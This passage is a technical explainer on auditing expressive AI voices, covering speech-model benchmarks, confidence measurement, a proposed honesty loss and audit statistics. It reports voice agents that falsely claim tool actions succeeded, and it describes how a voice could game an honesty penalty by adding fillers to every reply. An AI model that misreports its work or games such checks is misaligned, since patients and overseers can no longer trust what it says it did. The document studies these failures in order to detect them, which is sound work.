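| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, whose language model SASLM uses | 3.79 | 21.4% | 4.1% |
| EMOVA-7B, which uses emotion labels | 4.06 | 30.6% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 4.25 | 25.0% | 2.8% |
| SASLM, 3 billion parameters | 4.33 | 35.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini-TTS, given ideal style prompts | 4.41 | 45.0% | 7.6% |
| Doubao, a commercial system | 4.44 | 43.0% | 1.1% |

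SASLM beat a model ten times its size, which suggests that a more capable language model doesn't automatically have a more expressive voice. Three human raters also preferred SASLM to Qwen3-Omni-30B, with a win rate 14.2 percentage points above its loss rate. But they preferred GPT-4o-mini-TTS to SASLM by 16.7 points, so a well-chosen style prompt can still work better than this use of hidden states.

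To find out what the bottleneck contributed, the researchers compared four designs after the first two stages.

| What shapes the voice, besides the user's speech | Overall rating | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The words only | 4.17 | 3.6% |
| Hidden states added directly to the words | 4.20 | 8.3% |
| Hidden states that rescale and shift the words | 4.22 | 6.5% |
| The same, through the bottleneck | 4.31 | 4.7% |

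Using hidden states without the bottleneck made the speech harder to understand and barely more expressive. Adding the bottleneck recovered most of the lost clarity, but the gain over using only the words was 0.14 points. Removing the user's speech from the bottleneck version lowered its rating to 4.21, so the way the user sounded mattered almost as much as the hidden states.

Self-scoring then raised the rating from 4.31 to 4.33. When a 30-billion-parameter model did the scoring instead, it rose to 4.38.

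The researchers also tested how well a simple classifier could identify emotions from each kind of representation. It was right 18.1% of the time from the token embeddings, 41.4% from the hidden states and 64.5% from the intents. The intents can't contain more information about emotion than the hidden states they come from, so the bottleneck must have made that information easier to extract. A developer could run the same test for confidence, using questions that the model usually gets right and others that it often gets wrong. If the classifier could tell the two kinds of question apart using the hidden states but not the intents, the bottleneck would be discarding information about the model's confidence, or at least making it harder to use.

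### WavAlign: reward the words, demonstrate the voice

SASLM's third stage rewards whole spoken replies. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *WavAlign* that this kind of training can damage a voice when one model produces both text and speech. A reply contains many speech tokens, and a single score barely shows which ones were good. Most of the useful signal goes to the text tokens, and the speech tokens get noisy adjustments that can add up and spoil the rhythm or tone.

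The rewards came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores were also less reliable for sound than for content. Its rankings of several answers to the same question correlated only moderately with human raters' rankings on content (0.50 and 0.58 for two speech models) and much less on sound (0.15 and 0.29).

WavAlign therefore applies the reward only to text tokens. The voice learns from example recordings, which provide a target for every speech token. Training adjusts the balance between reward and examples as it goes:

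λ = 0.8 × g × v

λ is the share of the training signal that comes from rewards. The factor g approaches 1 when the best reply in a group scores well above 3 out of 5. The factor v is the variance of the group's scores divided by 4, the largest variance possible on that scale. If four replies score 2, 3, 4 and 5, their variance is 1.25, v is about 0.31 and λ is at most 0.25. If all four score 4, λ is zero, because the scores give no reason to prefer any of them. The system also smooths λ over time, and examples always supply at least a fifth of the signal.

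On VStyle, a benchmark that scores expressive speech from 1 to 5, WavAlign raised one model's average from 2.55 to 2.91. Rewarding all the tokens instead lowered the average to 2.43, and applying another preference method to all the tokens lowered it to 1.22. Human raters preferred the WavAlign version in 68.8% of comparisons and the original in 17.5%.

WavAlign suggests that a reward could teach a clinic's model to write "The image is too poor to be sure", but that the voice would need examples of how an unsure speaker says it. If all the example recordings sounded confident, the voice would probably read the hedge confidently.

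### A cheerful reply to a happy user

Hong and colleagues' method of scoring FreezeEmpath illustrates how researchers in this area often judge a voice. They give Gemini 2.5 Pro the spoken reply, the user's emotion and a transcript of the user's words. Under their instructions, the reply to a happy user "should be cheerful and enthusiastic", and a sad user should get a gentle, comforting voice. Gemini gives 10 if the tone fits the user's emotion and the speech sounds natural, 5 if only one is true and 1 if neither is.

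The prompt has no criterion for whether the system is sure. Suppose a patient is in a good mood because her holiday starts tomorrow, and she asks about her scan. A natural, cheerful reading of "no clear sign of cancer, but the image is poor" would score 10, while a natural, sober one would score 5, even though the sober one would give her a better idea of the result.

The researchers used this prompt to evaluate FreezeEmpath, not as a training reward. But an evaluation can also shape a product, because developers tend to keep the version that scores best. FreezeEmpath averaged 7.24 on this test, compared with 5.91 when a separate synthesizer with a neutral style read the same model's replies.

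The written replies in the training data also depended on the user's emotion. The researchers randomly assigned emotions to ordinary questions. One question, about the weight of a gaming mouse, was labeled "angry", and the reply acknowledged the user's frustration, gave the usual range of 60 to 90 grams and suggested a short break. Hong and colleagues argue that such mismatches are harmless because the language model stays unchanged and only has to learn what the emotion signal means.

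A voice can sound gentle when speaking to a sad patient and still sound unsure about the result, but cheerful enthusiasm is harder to combine with doubt. The user's mood and the model's confidence can vary independently, so training a voice to follow one doesn't teach it to follow the other. The training objectives for SASLM, WavAlign, FreezeEmpath and Sympatheia contain no term that compares how sure the voice sounds with how sure the model is.

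### Measuring the model's confidence

Training a voice to convey the model's confidence honestly would need a measure of that confidence, a way to predict how sure a recording will sound to listeners, and a penalty when the two differ. Research on written answers has made the most progress on measuring confidence.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, ask a model the same question 20 more times. Another model checks how many of the new answers support each claim in the original. If 12 of the 20 agree that the scan is clear, the model's confidence in that claim is 0.6. The other model also rates how decisive the original wording is, from 0 to 1. The faithfulness of an answer is then:

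F = 1 − (1/N) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

N is the number of claims, and Σ adds up their gaps. "The scan is clear" might have a decisiveness of 1, which gives F = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. "The scan is probably clear" might have a decisiveness of 0.7, which raises F to 0.9.

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on 10 sets of questions. Without special instructions, the models averaged about 0.5 or less on a version of this score that gives equal weight to different levels of confidence, which is about what random decisiveness would score. Simple requests to express uncertainty helped somewhat. The researchers' own prompts, which get a model to reflect on its confidence, improved faithfulness by up to 61%. These improvements would also give a voice that follows the text fewer overconfident sentences to read.

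A model can be consistent and still wrong, however. If it gives the same wrong answer 20 times, it gets a confidence of 1, and a faithful voice would sound certain. A developer should also check the confidence figures against questions with known answers. If claims with a measured confidence of 0.9 turn out to be right only 70% of the time, the voice should aim to convey a confidence of 0.7. Better accuracy estimates won't fix the wording by themselves. In Liu and colleagues' tests, two techniques designed to improve those estimates made the wording much less faithful.

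Token probabilities may be a better starting point where they are available. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared measures of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities matched accuracy best, followed by consistency, then hedging words, and last the percentages stated by the model. All the measures worked better in English than in the other languages, so a clinic would have to check them in each language it uses.

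Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3 that expressed high confidence in its correct answers and in many of its wrong ones. After training, it gave low confidence to many of those wrong answers without simply lowering its confidence everywhere. The paper also describes a model trained to insert an uncertainty marker while reasoning. A developer could pass either the stated confidence or the marker to a voice synthesizer.

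### Predicting how sure a voice will sound

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had people rate the confidence of 10,000 written statements from 0 to 100, then trained a small model to predict the ratings. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5, and it was fast enough to use during training. A voice would need a similar model trained on recordings, because the same words can sound more or less sure.

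The error is low partly because the researchers kept only 12,762 of 50,000 ratings, dropping those far from the average for each level of confidence. This removes careless answers but also some genuine disagreement. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. People also took the word to mean a higher probability when it described a more serious condition, such as deafness rather than insomnia. Terranova and colleagues argue that a single number can't capture how people understand such phrases, and the same is probably true of tones of voice.

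Software can already detect some of a speaker's doubt. Pon-Barry and Shieber (2011), in *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech*, trained a model to estimate people's certainty from prosody and to predict which phrase they were unsure about. Identifying the phrase would be useful for the scan sentence, where the doubt should apply to the result and not to the advice to repeat the scan. But training a voice model requires an estimate of how sure its speech will sound to patients, which may differ from how sure a human speaker with the same prosody would be.

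Making a voice sound doubtful takes more than adding one cue. Stokes and colleagues used markup to make their spoken forecasts sound uncertain, with pauses, a slower pace and a lower pitch. Yet *From Delays to Densities* (2024) lists lower pitch among the cues that make speakers sound more confident, so the lower pitch may have counteracted the slower pace. Microsoft also describes one of the voices in the forecast experiment as having "soft-spoken confidence". A developer who wants to convey doubt has to test the finished recording, including the choice of voice.

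### A penalty for sounding too sure

A simple loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, could be:

L = L_speech + λ × average of (p − c)²

L_speech is the usual loss for clear, natural speech, and c is the measured chance that the claim is right. Each listener's estimate of that chance after hearing the recording is p, and the average is over listeners. The weight λ, which is unrelated to WavAlign's, sets how much honesty matters relative to L_speech.

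Suppose the model writes "The scan is clear" with a 55% chance of being right. The table uses invented figures to compare three readings of the sentence, with λ = 1.

| Reading | Listeners' estimates | L_speech | Honesty penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and firm | All 95% | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Slower, with a pause before "clear" | All 60% | 0.35 | 0.0025 | 0.3525 |
| Ambiguous | Half 95%, half 15% | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.46 |

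Without the honesty penalty, training would favor the bright reading over the slower one because the bright reading is slightly more fluent. Once λ exceeds about 0.32, training favors the slower reading. The loss should use each listener's error, not the error of their average estimate. For the ambiguous reading, the average estimate is exactly 55%, but every listener is wrong by 40 points.

A clinic might penalize overconfidence more heavily than excessive doubt, because false reassurance does more harm. The voice would then tend to sound less sure than the model is. That may be a sensible safety margin, but it makes the voice less accurate, so the clinic should choose it deliberately.

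People can't rate every recording during training, so a model would have to predict p. SASLM's selection step could then favor the readings with the smallest penalty. WavAlign's results suggest that training on examples first would be safer. A developer could record sentences at several levels of certainty, have listeners rate how confident each recording sounds, and pair it with answers that warrant that much confidence.

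A separate synthesizer would also have to receive c, because no amount of training can make up for information it never gets.

### How the training can go wrong

A model that grades its own voice can repeat its mistakes. Suppose SASLM predicted p itself and estimated that the bright reading sounded only 60% sure. It would calculate a penalty of 0.0025 instead of the correct 0.16, and keep the reading. Human raters generally agreed with SASLM's choices between recordings, but they were judging emotion, prosody and quality. A developer training a voice for honesty would need a separate judge, and would need to check it regularly against new listeners.

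Rewards can also encourage exaggeration. SASLM's scoring rubric gives half marks for emotion when the delivery is too weak, as when rage comes out as mild annoyance, but doesn't cover delivery that is too strong. Its "Anti-Exaggeration" rule is meant to keep the judge from imagining emotion in a flat voice. The instructions for generating training speech allow only normal or high intensity and forbid words such as "slightly". The final EchoMind evaluation does check whether the intensity is appropriate, but the training speech may still include few examples of mild concern, which is close to the right tone for the scan result.

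Another measure in that evaluation rates a voice as more expressive when its pitch varies more. Yet *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) lists greater variation in pitch among the signs of doubt. A higher score could therefore mean that a voice sounds livelier or less sure.

The filler "uh" lowers perceived confidence more than changes of speed or pitch do, so a voice could reduce its honesty penalty by adding it to every reply. Suppose half of the model's answers have a 95% chance of being right and half have a 55% chance. A voice that always sounds 95% sure has an average penalty of 0.08. If it says "uh" often enough to sound 75% sure every time, the average penalty falls to 0.04, but patients still can't tell which answers are more reliable. A developer would have to check that the voice sounds surer when it gives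 those answers.

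## Designing an audit that compares display with output

Even with a display policy and a carefully chosen voice, a clinic still has to find out what patients hear. An audit compares what people take the voice, face or emoji to mean with what the system's records show was true at that moment. The steps, in order, are:

1. Record the text, audio, animation commands, tool events and any confidence estimate on one clock.
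2. Choose test items that cover the states in the display policy.
3. Change one thing at a time.
4. Have people rate the display without the words.
5. Compare their ratings with the recorded facts.
6. Report the mismatches by kind and by severity.

### Recording a call on one clock

The text log should contain exactly what reached the synthesizer, including any tags that the app removes from the transcript. The audio should be a recording of what the phone played, because the server may have generated a sentence that the patient never heard in full. For an avatar, the developer also needs a record of every expression command and idle movement, and the name of the program that issued each one.

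Each tool call needs more than one log entry. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes between producing a tool call, sending it and finding out what happened afterward. The clinic's system could write a valid booking request and never send it, or send it and have the booking system reject it. If the log recorded only the request, "You're booked" would look true in both cases.

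Estimating confidence by asking the model the same question 20 times is too slow for a live call, but the developer can do it afterward using the saved input and the same version of the model.

These records come from different machines, so small timing errors can change the apparent order of events. If the phone's clock is half a second ahead of the server's, an "I'm checking" that came just before the tool call will seem to have come after it. Synchronizing both machines with the same time server should keep the error small compared with the gaps between the events being compared.

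### Choosing the items

The items should include ordinary replies with nothing wrong, so raters don't learn to expect a problem. They should also include moments when the system should do nothing. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), another survey, describes a benchmark in which the user sometimes talks to someone else and the right response may be silence. If a patient tells her husband "We should book Thursday", a cheerful "Great, I'll book that" is a mistake even if the booking goes through.

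Planting some mismatches is also useful because it shows whether the raters notice them. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) made clips whose emotion didn't suit the text by changing only the emotion tag sent to a synthesizer. Human agreement about these clips was moderate, at 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. With only 46 items, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.77. A clinic therefore needs several raters for each clip and should report how many of the planted mismatches they missed.

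If the test callers are synthetic, their tone needs checking too, because some products respond to it. An ordinary accuracy check won't cover tone. Under the instructions in *EVA-Bench* (2026), for example, the judge is to treat a tag such as "firm" as a description of the simulated caller's delivery and check only the words, so a caller who was supposed to sound firm could pass while sounding timid.

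To find out what caused a display, the developer needs pairs of calls that differ in only one respect. *Hear2Act* (2026), which tests whether assistants act on a user's tone, does this in 480 scenarios. Only the information available to the assistant changes within each comparison, while the scenario, the user's needs and the instructions stay the same. The clinic can test its style prompt in the same way, with several takes of each version.

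### Rating the display without the words

A listener who hears "no clear sign of cancer" may rate the sentence instead of the voice. One solution is to filter out the higher frequencies until the words are unintelligible. This preserves the melody, pace and pauses but loses some of the voice quality. Another is to use listeners who don't speak the language, though they may interpret the pitch as they would in their own. For an avatar, the clinic can mute the clip and hide the captions.

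Each rater could score how sure, how serious and how pleased the speaker seems, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The raters shouldn't know which version they are hearing or what is in the logs.

A separate group should then hear the clips with the words, as a patient would, and answer a practical question such as "Does this person need another scan?" This group is needed because filtering hides which word the voice stressed, and stress can change the scan sentence's meaning. The first group rates what the display suggests by itself, and the second group's answers show whether that changes what people conclude.

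The clinic should decide in advance what counts as a mismatch. It might count a clip as a mismatch if at least 20% of listeners draw a conclusion that the records contradict, because an average rating would hide such a minority.

### Matching answers the model is and isn't sure of

To test for a content mismatch, the developer can reuse the comparison suggested earlier for speech-to-speech models. The model answers one set of questions that it gets right about 95% of the time and another that it gets right about 55% of the time. All are yes-or-no questions, which keeps the wording of the answers the same. Listeners then estimate the chance that each answer is right. If their estimates average 90% for the first set and 88% for the second, the voice conveys almost none of the 40-point difference in accuracy.

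The developer should repeat the test with the model free to choose its own words, having one group read the answers and another hear them. Suppose readers give the doubtful answers a 65% chance of being right because they notice the hedges, while listeners give them 80%. The voice is then making the hedges less noticeable, and the developer should change how it reads them. If readers also say 80%, the wording itself is too confident.

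Software can help explain the ratings by measuring signs of doubt such as pauses and a slower pace. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* warns that counts of fillers such as "uh" may be unreliable when taken from automatic transcripts. A developer should therefore look for fillers in the audio instead.

### Comparing "I'm checking" with the tool log

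An activity mismatch is easier to test for, because the developer can compare the time of the phrase with the time the tool call began. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both times for six voice systems, using 100 recordings of people making requests. The table gives the average times for five of the systems, in seconds after the user stopped speaking.

| System | First word | First tool call |
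|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 6.36 | 3.89 |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 3.95 | 2.21 |
| Grok | 5.97 | 0.63 |
| Ultravox v0.7 | 3.88 | 6.01 |
| Cascaded system | 8.78 | 3.15 |

Ultravox was the only one that usually spoke before it called a tool. It used a filler such as "Let me check on that" in 88% of its responses, and the tool call came on average about two seconds after the first word. "Let me check" is a promise, so it is true if the check follows, whereas "I'm checking" would be said about two seconds before the check began. That early claim would hardly matter to a patient unless the tool call never happened.

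An audit should therefore sort these phrases by whether the call started before the phrase ended, started later, or never started. The developer should also check when the work stopped, because "Still working on this" becomes false once the booking system returns an error.

The audit program has to check that a tool call matches what the voice said it would do, as well as how soon the call follows. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, a user asking about flights changed both the destination and the date. Ultravox interrupted with "I'll update your passport number right away", then called the correct flight tool about 1.2 seconds later. A program that checked only whether a tool call soon followed would have passed this response.

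The opposite mismatch is silence while the system is working. Gemini Live 3.1 said nothing in 22 of the 100 tests, but in 86% of those cases it had called a tool. A patient who heard nothing might repeat her request and end up with two appointments.

To detect false claims of success, an audit needs each tool call's result as well as its start time. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to examine speech and tool records together for 3,300 simulated calls to a fictional bank. It found at least 27 cases in which the agent's account didn't match the records, spread across 10 of the 11 voice systems tested. In 14 of these, nothing in the tool records supported the agent's claim. In four, the agent contradicted what a tool had returned, and in nine it announced something too early or misdescribed the existing state. One agent told a caller that it had canceled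 a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but the records showed a single order and no cancellation.

The true number is probably higher, because Meyer and colleagues looked for mismatches only among 1,290 failed grading criteria, and few of the 27 came from a criterion that directly required a truthful account. A clinic could apply a stricter rule from *SALMONN-duo* (2026), which scores the assistant zero if it claims that a lookup or change succeeded when the tool failed, returned nothing or never finished.

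### Changing only the synthesizer's settings

To test whether a voice misrepresents the model's inner state, the developer sends one finished reply from the model to the synthesizer twice, once with a "warm" style prompt and once with a plain one. Because the reply is the same in both recordings, any difference in how listeners hear them comes from the style prompt. If listeners rate how relieved the speaker sounds at 70 out of 100 in the warm version and 25 in the plain one, the developer can't present the added warmth as a sign of how the model feels.

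The test doesn't rule out that the model has a state resembling relief. An unchanged rating also wouldn't show that the voice reflects such a state, because the relief might come from the words or the synthesizer's default manner.

Researchers with access to the model's internals could run the reverse test. They would strengthen or weaken an emotion pattern, as Anthropic's researchers did with "desperate" and "calm", while keeping the text and settings fixed, and check whether listeners hear a difference. This test suits speech-to-speech models, in which a style prompt might also change the internal state.

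### What existing benchmarks measure

Several benchmarks already score voices, but mostly for whether they say the right words or respond suitably to the user's mood. *TELEVAL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a test of Chinese spoken conversation, compares a model's written reply with a transcript of its speech. The score is 1 minus the error rate. A voice would lose points for dropping "and should be repeated" from the scan result, but it could read every word in a cheerful tone and still score 100%.

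TELEVAL scores vocal emotion separately. Human annotators decide which emotions would suit a reply, and a classifier estimates the probability of each emotion in the recording. The reply's score is the highest probability for any suitable emotion. GPT-4o's audio model scored 98.1% for matching its own text but 24.1% for vocal emotion, where the best model scored 51.7%. The emotion scores are average probabilities, so 24.1% is not the share of GPT-4o's replies that had a suitable tone. The scoring usually excludes "neutral" unless it is the dominant label, so a deliberately plain delivery could score badly.

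*VocalBench-zh* (2025) has a more striking result for Qwen3-Omni, an open-weight model from China. Its replies to emotional users were adequate in 98.8% of cases for their words but only 40.6% for their tone, and 40.0% were adequate for both. "Adequate" means a score of at least 3 out of 5. For tone, the score is:

a = Σ pᵢrᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability a classifier assigns to each of five emotions in the voice (angry, sad, happy, surprised and neutral), and rᵢ is a rating of how well that emotion suits the user's. An AI model proposed the ratings and people refined them.

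Suppose a neutral voice rates 4 for an angry user and a happy one rates 1. If the classifier gives a reply a 60% chance of being neutral and a 40% chance of being happy, the reply scores 2.8 and fails. At 70% and 30%, it scores 3.1 and passes. Many real replies may have been this close to the pass mark, since Qwen3-Omni averaged 2.94 for tone and all 15 systems averaged between 2.94 and 3.17. The tone was therefore not necessarily badly wrong in the 59.4% of replies that failed, and a slightly different pass mark could change the 40.6% pass rate a great deal.

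The benchmark also doesn't compare the tone with the reply's own words or with the model's confidence, and doubt isn't one of its five emotions. A gentle answer to a sad patient could pass even if the model had low confidence in it.

*SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can produce a tone on request, change it partway through a sentence and adapt it to the user. An AI judge compares each recording with one from a fixed baseline model. A clinic could use such results to choose a voice that can sound unsure, but they wouldn't show whether it does so at the right times.

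Some scoring rules might reward the wrong delivery. *EmoS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades replies from 1 to 4 for emotional intelligence, and one of its ten tasks is to soften the impact of negative information through both words and tone. That is often kind, but a voice that softens "should be repeated" too much could make the repeat scan sound optional. A clinic using such a score should also ask listeners whether they understood that they needed the scan.

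### What the GPT‑Live system card scores

In a system card, a developer reports safety tests of a model. For GPT‑Live, OpenAI scored replies to real users' prompts in six categories: sexual content, illicit behavior, mental health, personal data, emotional reliance and self-harm. A second set of tests used synthetic prompts and added two categories, hate and gore. The table compares the main GPT‑Live model with the older Advanced Voice Mode in the three categories closest to the scan example. Higher scores are better.

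| Category | Real prompts, older model | Real prompts, GPT‑Live | Synthetic prompts, older model | Synthetic prompts, GPT‑Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

OpenAI reports that the drop in emotional reliance was not statistically significant. It built its tests with real prompts around cases that the older models had handled less than ideally. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it favors the new model, because a different model will do better on some of those cases by chance.

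For the real prompts, OpenAI transcribed the user's audio, generated the model's response and evaluated that response for safety. It doesn't say whether the model received the audio or the transcript, or whether the evaluator listened to the reply or read it. If both steps used text, the test couldn't detect a problem that existed only in the voice. For the synthetic prompts, OpenAI converted written text into speech and gave the model the audio, but it doesn't say how it evaluated the replies.

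The card reports no measure of whether the tone fits the content. A bright reading of the scan sentence would probably pass in every category, since it contains nothing sexual, hateful or illegal. The closest category is emotional reliance, which an affectionate voice might encourage, but it concerns the effect on the user, not whether the affection is genuine. OpenAI's testers also looked for problems such as impersonation and manipulation, where tone could matter, but the card gives no scores for that work. OpenAI may measure tone privately, but outsiders can't tell from the card how often GPT‑Live sounds surer than it should.

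### Reporting 30 mismatches in 200 clips

Suppose the clinic's audit finds a mismatch in 30 of 200 clips, or 15%. A single percentage would count a slightly premature "I'm checking" the same as a false all-clear, so the audit should report them separately. *EchoChat* (2026) similarly grades tone by severity. A slight mismatch of pace lowers a reply's score only slightly, but an excited voice for a user who is breaking down limits the audio score to 2 out of 5. That rule is based on the user's mood, whereas a clinic should grade severity by what a patient might do as a result of the mismatch.

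In this invented breakdown, each clip appears once, under its most serious mismatch.

| Kind | Minor | Could change a decision | Could cause serious harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 6 | 5 | 3 | 14 |
| Activity | 7 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Inner state | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 17 | 10 | 3 | 30 |

Another 200 clips would probably give a somewhat different total. The Wilson interval estimates the plausible range, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of clips and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

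[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.15 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 10.7% to 20.6%. This range applies to the audit's mix of items, not to the clinic's ordinary calls. If the developer chose many difficult cases, the rate in ordinary calls could be much lower.

The clinic then changes the voice and hopes to halve the rate to 7.5%. It would need about 280 clips from before the change and 280 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a real halving at the usual 5% significance level. With 200 each time, the chance is about 66%, so the audit would miss a successful fix about one time in three.

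Testing the same items before and after the change can reduce the number needed. Suppose the change fixes 19 of the original 30 mismatches but causes 4 new ones, leaving 15. At those rates, about 160 items, each tested in both versions, would be enough. This works only if the same items tend to produce mismatches each time. If mismatches occur at random from one take to the next, the clinic still needs about 280.

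Repeated takes can also make an audit look larger than it is. If the 200 clips are ten takes each of 20 sentences, and takes of the same sentence have a correlation of 0.3, they provide about as much information as 54 independent clips. The interval then widens to roughly 8% to 27%. Adding new sentences would narrow it more than adding takes of the same ones.

For the three most serious mismatches, the interval is 0.5% to 4.3%, and detecting a halving of their rate would take about 3,100 clips before the change and 3,100 after. A clinic shouldn't wait to collect that many clips, since it can trace each of the three mismatches to its cause, fix it, and test many new sentences of the same kind, such as results that combine a reassuring finding with a poor image.

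## Checking whether an AI judge can hear the mismatch

An audit can require thousands of clips, and paying several people to listen to each one after every change to the voice would be slow and expensive. Many researchers therefore use an audio judge, an AI model that scores recordings in place of human raters. But a judge can base its score mostly on the words, even when it receives the audio. If it marks the delivery as serious because it detects the word "cancer", it will miss the bright voice that the clinic wants to find.

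How far to trust an AI judge depends on the task. In *AudioJudge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) found that audio judges could rank 13 speech systems in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of up to 0.91. But with a basic prompt, GPT-4o's audio model picked the faster of two clips only 46.9% of the time, no better than guessing, while people were right 77.8% of the time. The rankings averaged over many clips and also depended on what the systems said. A clinic might use such a judge to predict which product people would prefer overall, but not to tell whether one reading of the scan sentence was too brisk.

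### When the words and the voice disagree

Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, built a set of recordings called EMIS to test whether audio models follow the words or the tone of voice. GPT-4.5 wrote 104 sentences. Some named an emotion ("I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!"), some implied one and some were neutral. Three synthesizers read every sentence in an angry, a happy, a neutral and a sad voice, which made 1,248 clips. The researchers prompted four audio models to judge the emotion by tone of voice alone.

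The table covers the sentences that named an emotion. The ranges are across the three synthesizers.

| Model | Answer matched the tone | Answer matched the words |
|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2 | 26% | 96–97% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 25–29% | 94–100% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 26% | 97–99% |
| SALMONN | 27–29% | 80–90% |
| A specialized emotion recognizer | 48–53% | 27–31% |

The words and tone matched in a quarter of the clips, so a model that judged tone only by the words would be right 25% of the time. The four models scored barely higher. Across all the sentences, the association between their answers and the words was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V), compared with 0.08 for the tone.

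Some of the clips conveyed the intended tone poorly. Forty people identified it in 39% to 62% of the synthetic clips, depending on the synthesizer, and in 71% of real recordings. That helps explain why the models often missed the tone, but not why they followed the words so closely even when told to ignore them. Two of the models got the tone right somewhat more often when the words were neutral, so they could make some use of tone when the words didn't suggest an answer.

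A model might follow the words because it never registers the tone, or because it registers the tone and doesn't use it. Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*. They gave six audio models recordings along with text that contradicted the voice, such as a claim that a female speaker was male. On average, the models followed the text 78% of the time. In Qwen2-Audio, a simple classifier could identify the speaker's gender perfectly from the model's internal activity, yet the model usually repeated the false claim. Amplifying the audio signal inside the model didn't help, but blocking the influence of the false claim while the model wrote its answer cut how often it repeated the wrong gender from 100% to 43%.

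This detailed analysis covers only one model, and a speaker's gender is easier to detect than their doubt. Still, the analysis suggests that clearer recordings won't necessarily fix a judge that relies on text.

A developer also has reason to be careful about what else she puts in the judge's prompt. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six judges could identify eight emotions in acted speech. Gemini 3 Flash was right 47% of the time from the audio alone. Adding a written description with a wrong emotion label reduced its accuracy to 10%, and GPT-Audio's from 29% to zero. When given a separate classifier's labels and no audio, five of the six judges scored 80%, which was the classifier's own accuracy, so they could have got that score by copying its labels.

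A clinic should not give the judge the style prompts or emotion tags. If the judge reads "warm" in the log, it may report a warm voice regardless of what the synthesizer produced.

### Measuring how far apart the words and voice are

EMIS uses conflicts that researchers made on purpose. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, measured the conflicts that already exist in recordings of acted sentences, the television series *Friends* and opinion videos. They placed the words and the voice on three scales, each from −1 to 1. Valence is how pleasant the emotion is, arousal is how energetic it is, and dominance is how much in control the speaker seems. The conflict is the distance between the two positions:

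d = √(ΔV² + ΔA² + ΔD²)

ΔV, ΔA and ΔD are the differences between words and voice in valence, arousal and dominance. As an invented example, suppose the words of the scan sentence score −0.5, 0.1 and −0.2, and a bright voice scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. The distance is √(1 + 0.16 + 0.16), or about 1.15. A sober voice at −0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 would be only about 0.37 from the words. Jing and Laban converted each clip's distance into a probability that the clip belongs to the more conflicted of two groups.

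When GPT-audio received both the recording and the transcript, a rise of one standard deviation in this score multiplied the odds of an error by 1.15 to 1.25, depending on the collection. At 1.25, an error rate of 20% would become about 24%. The size of this modest effect depended on the model and on how the researchers calculated the score. Two other model families showed no significant effect on the *Friends* clips or the opinion videos.

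Jing and Laban argue that these models don't simply ignore the voice. If they did, conflict between the words and the voice would cause no more errors with the recording than without it. The acted sentences support this argument, but in the other two collections, adding the recording didn't significantly change how many errors conflict caused. Better evidence comes from another model, GLM-4-Voice, which changed more than a third of its answers on the acted sentences when it received the audio but became no more accurate.

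The distance could help a clinic choose clips for people to check, since it agreed fairly well with human judgments of conflict (correlations of 0.58 to 0.65). But it scores the words by averaging their individual ratings, so "No clear sign of cancer" and "a clear sign of cancer" would get similar scores, although they mean opposite things.

### Detecting the tone and knowing what suits it

A judge that gives a wrong verdict may have missed the tone, or it may have detected the tone without knowing what response would suit it. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, designed a test that separates these failures. Each item has one sentence from a user, spoken with two different emotions, and two replies, one suited to each emotion. A patient might say "I got my results today" happily or sadly, and the judge has to pick the reply that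 fits. The transcript is the same both times, so a judge that uses only the words has to guess.

The researchers also tried an easier version, in which the judge received both recordings and matched them to the two replies. In a harder version, a user became frustrated at different points in a longer conversation, and the right reply depended on when that happened. The table shows accuracy when the judge was prompted to pay attention to emotion. Guessing would score 50% in every version.

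| Judge | One sentence, one recording | One sentence, both recordings | Long conversation, one recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3% | 91.0% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1% | 86.0% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 55.9% | 49.2% |
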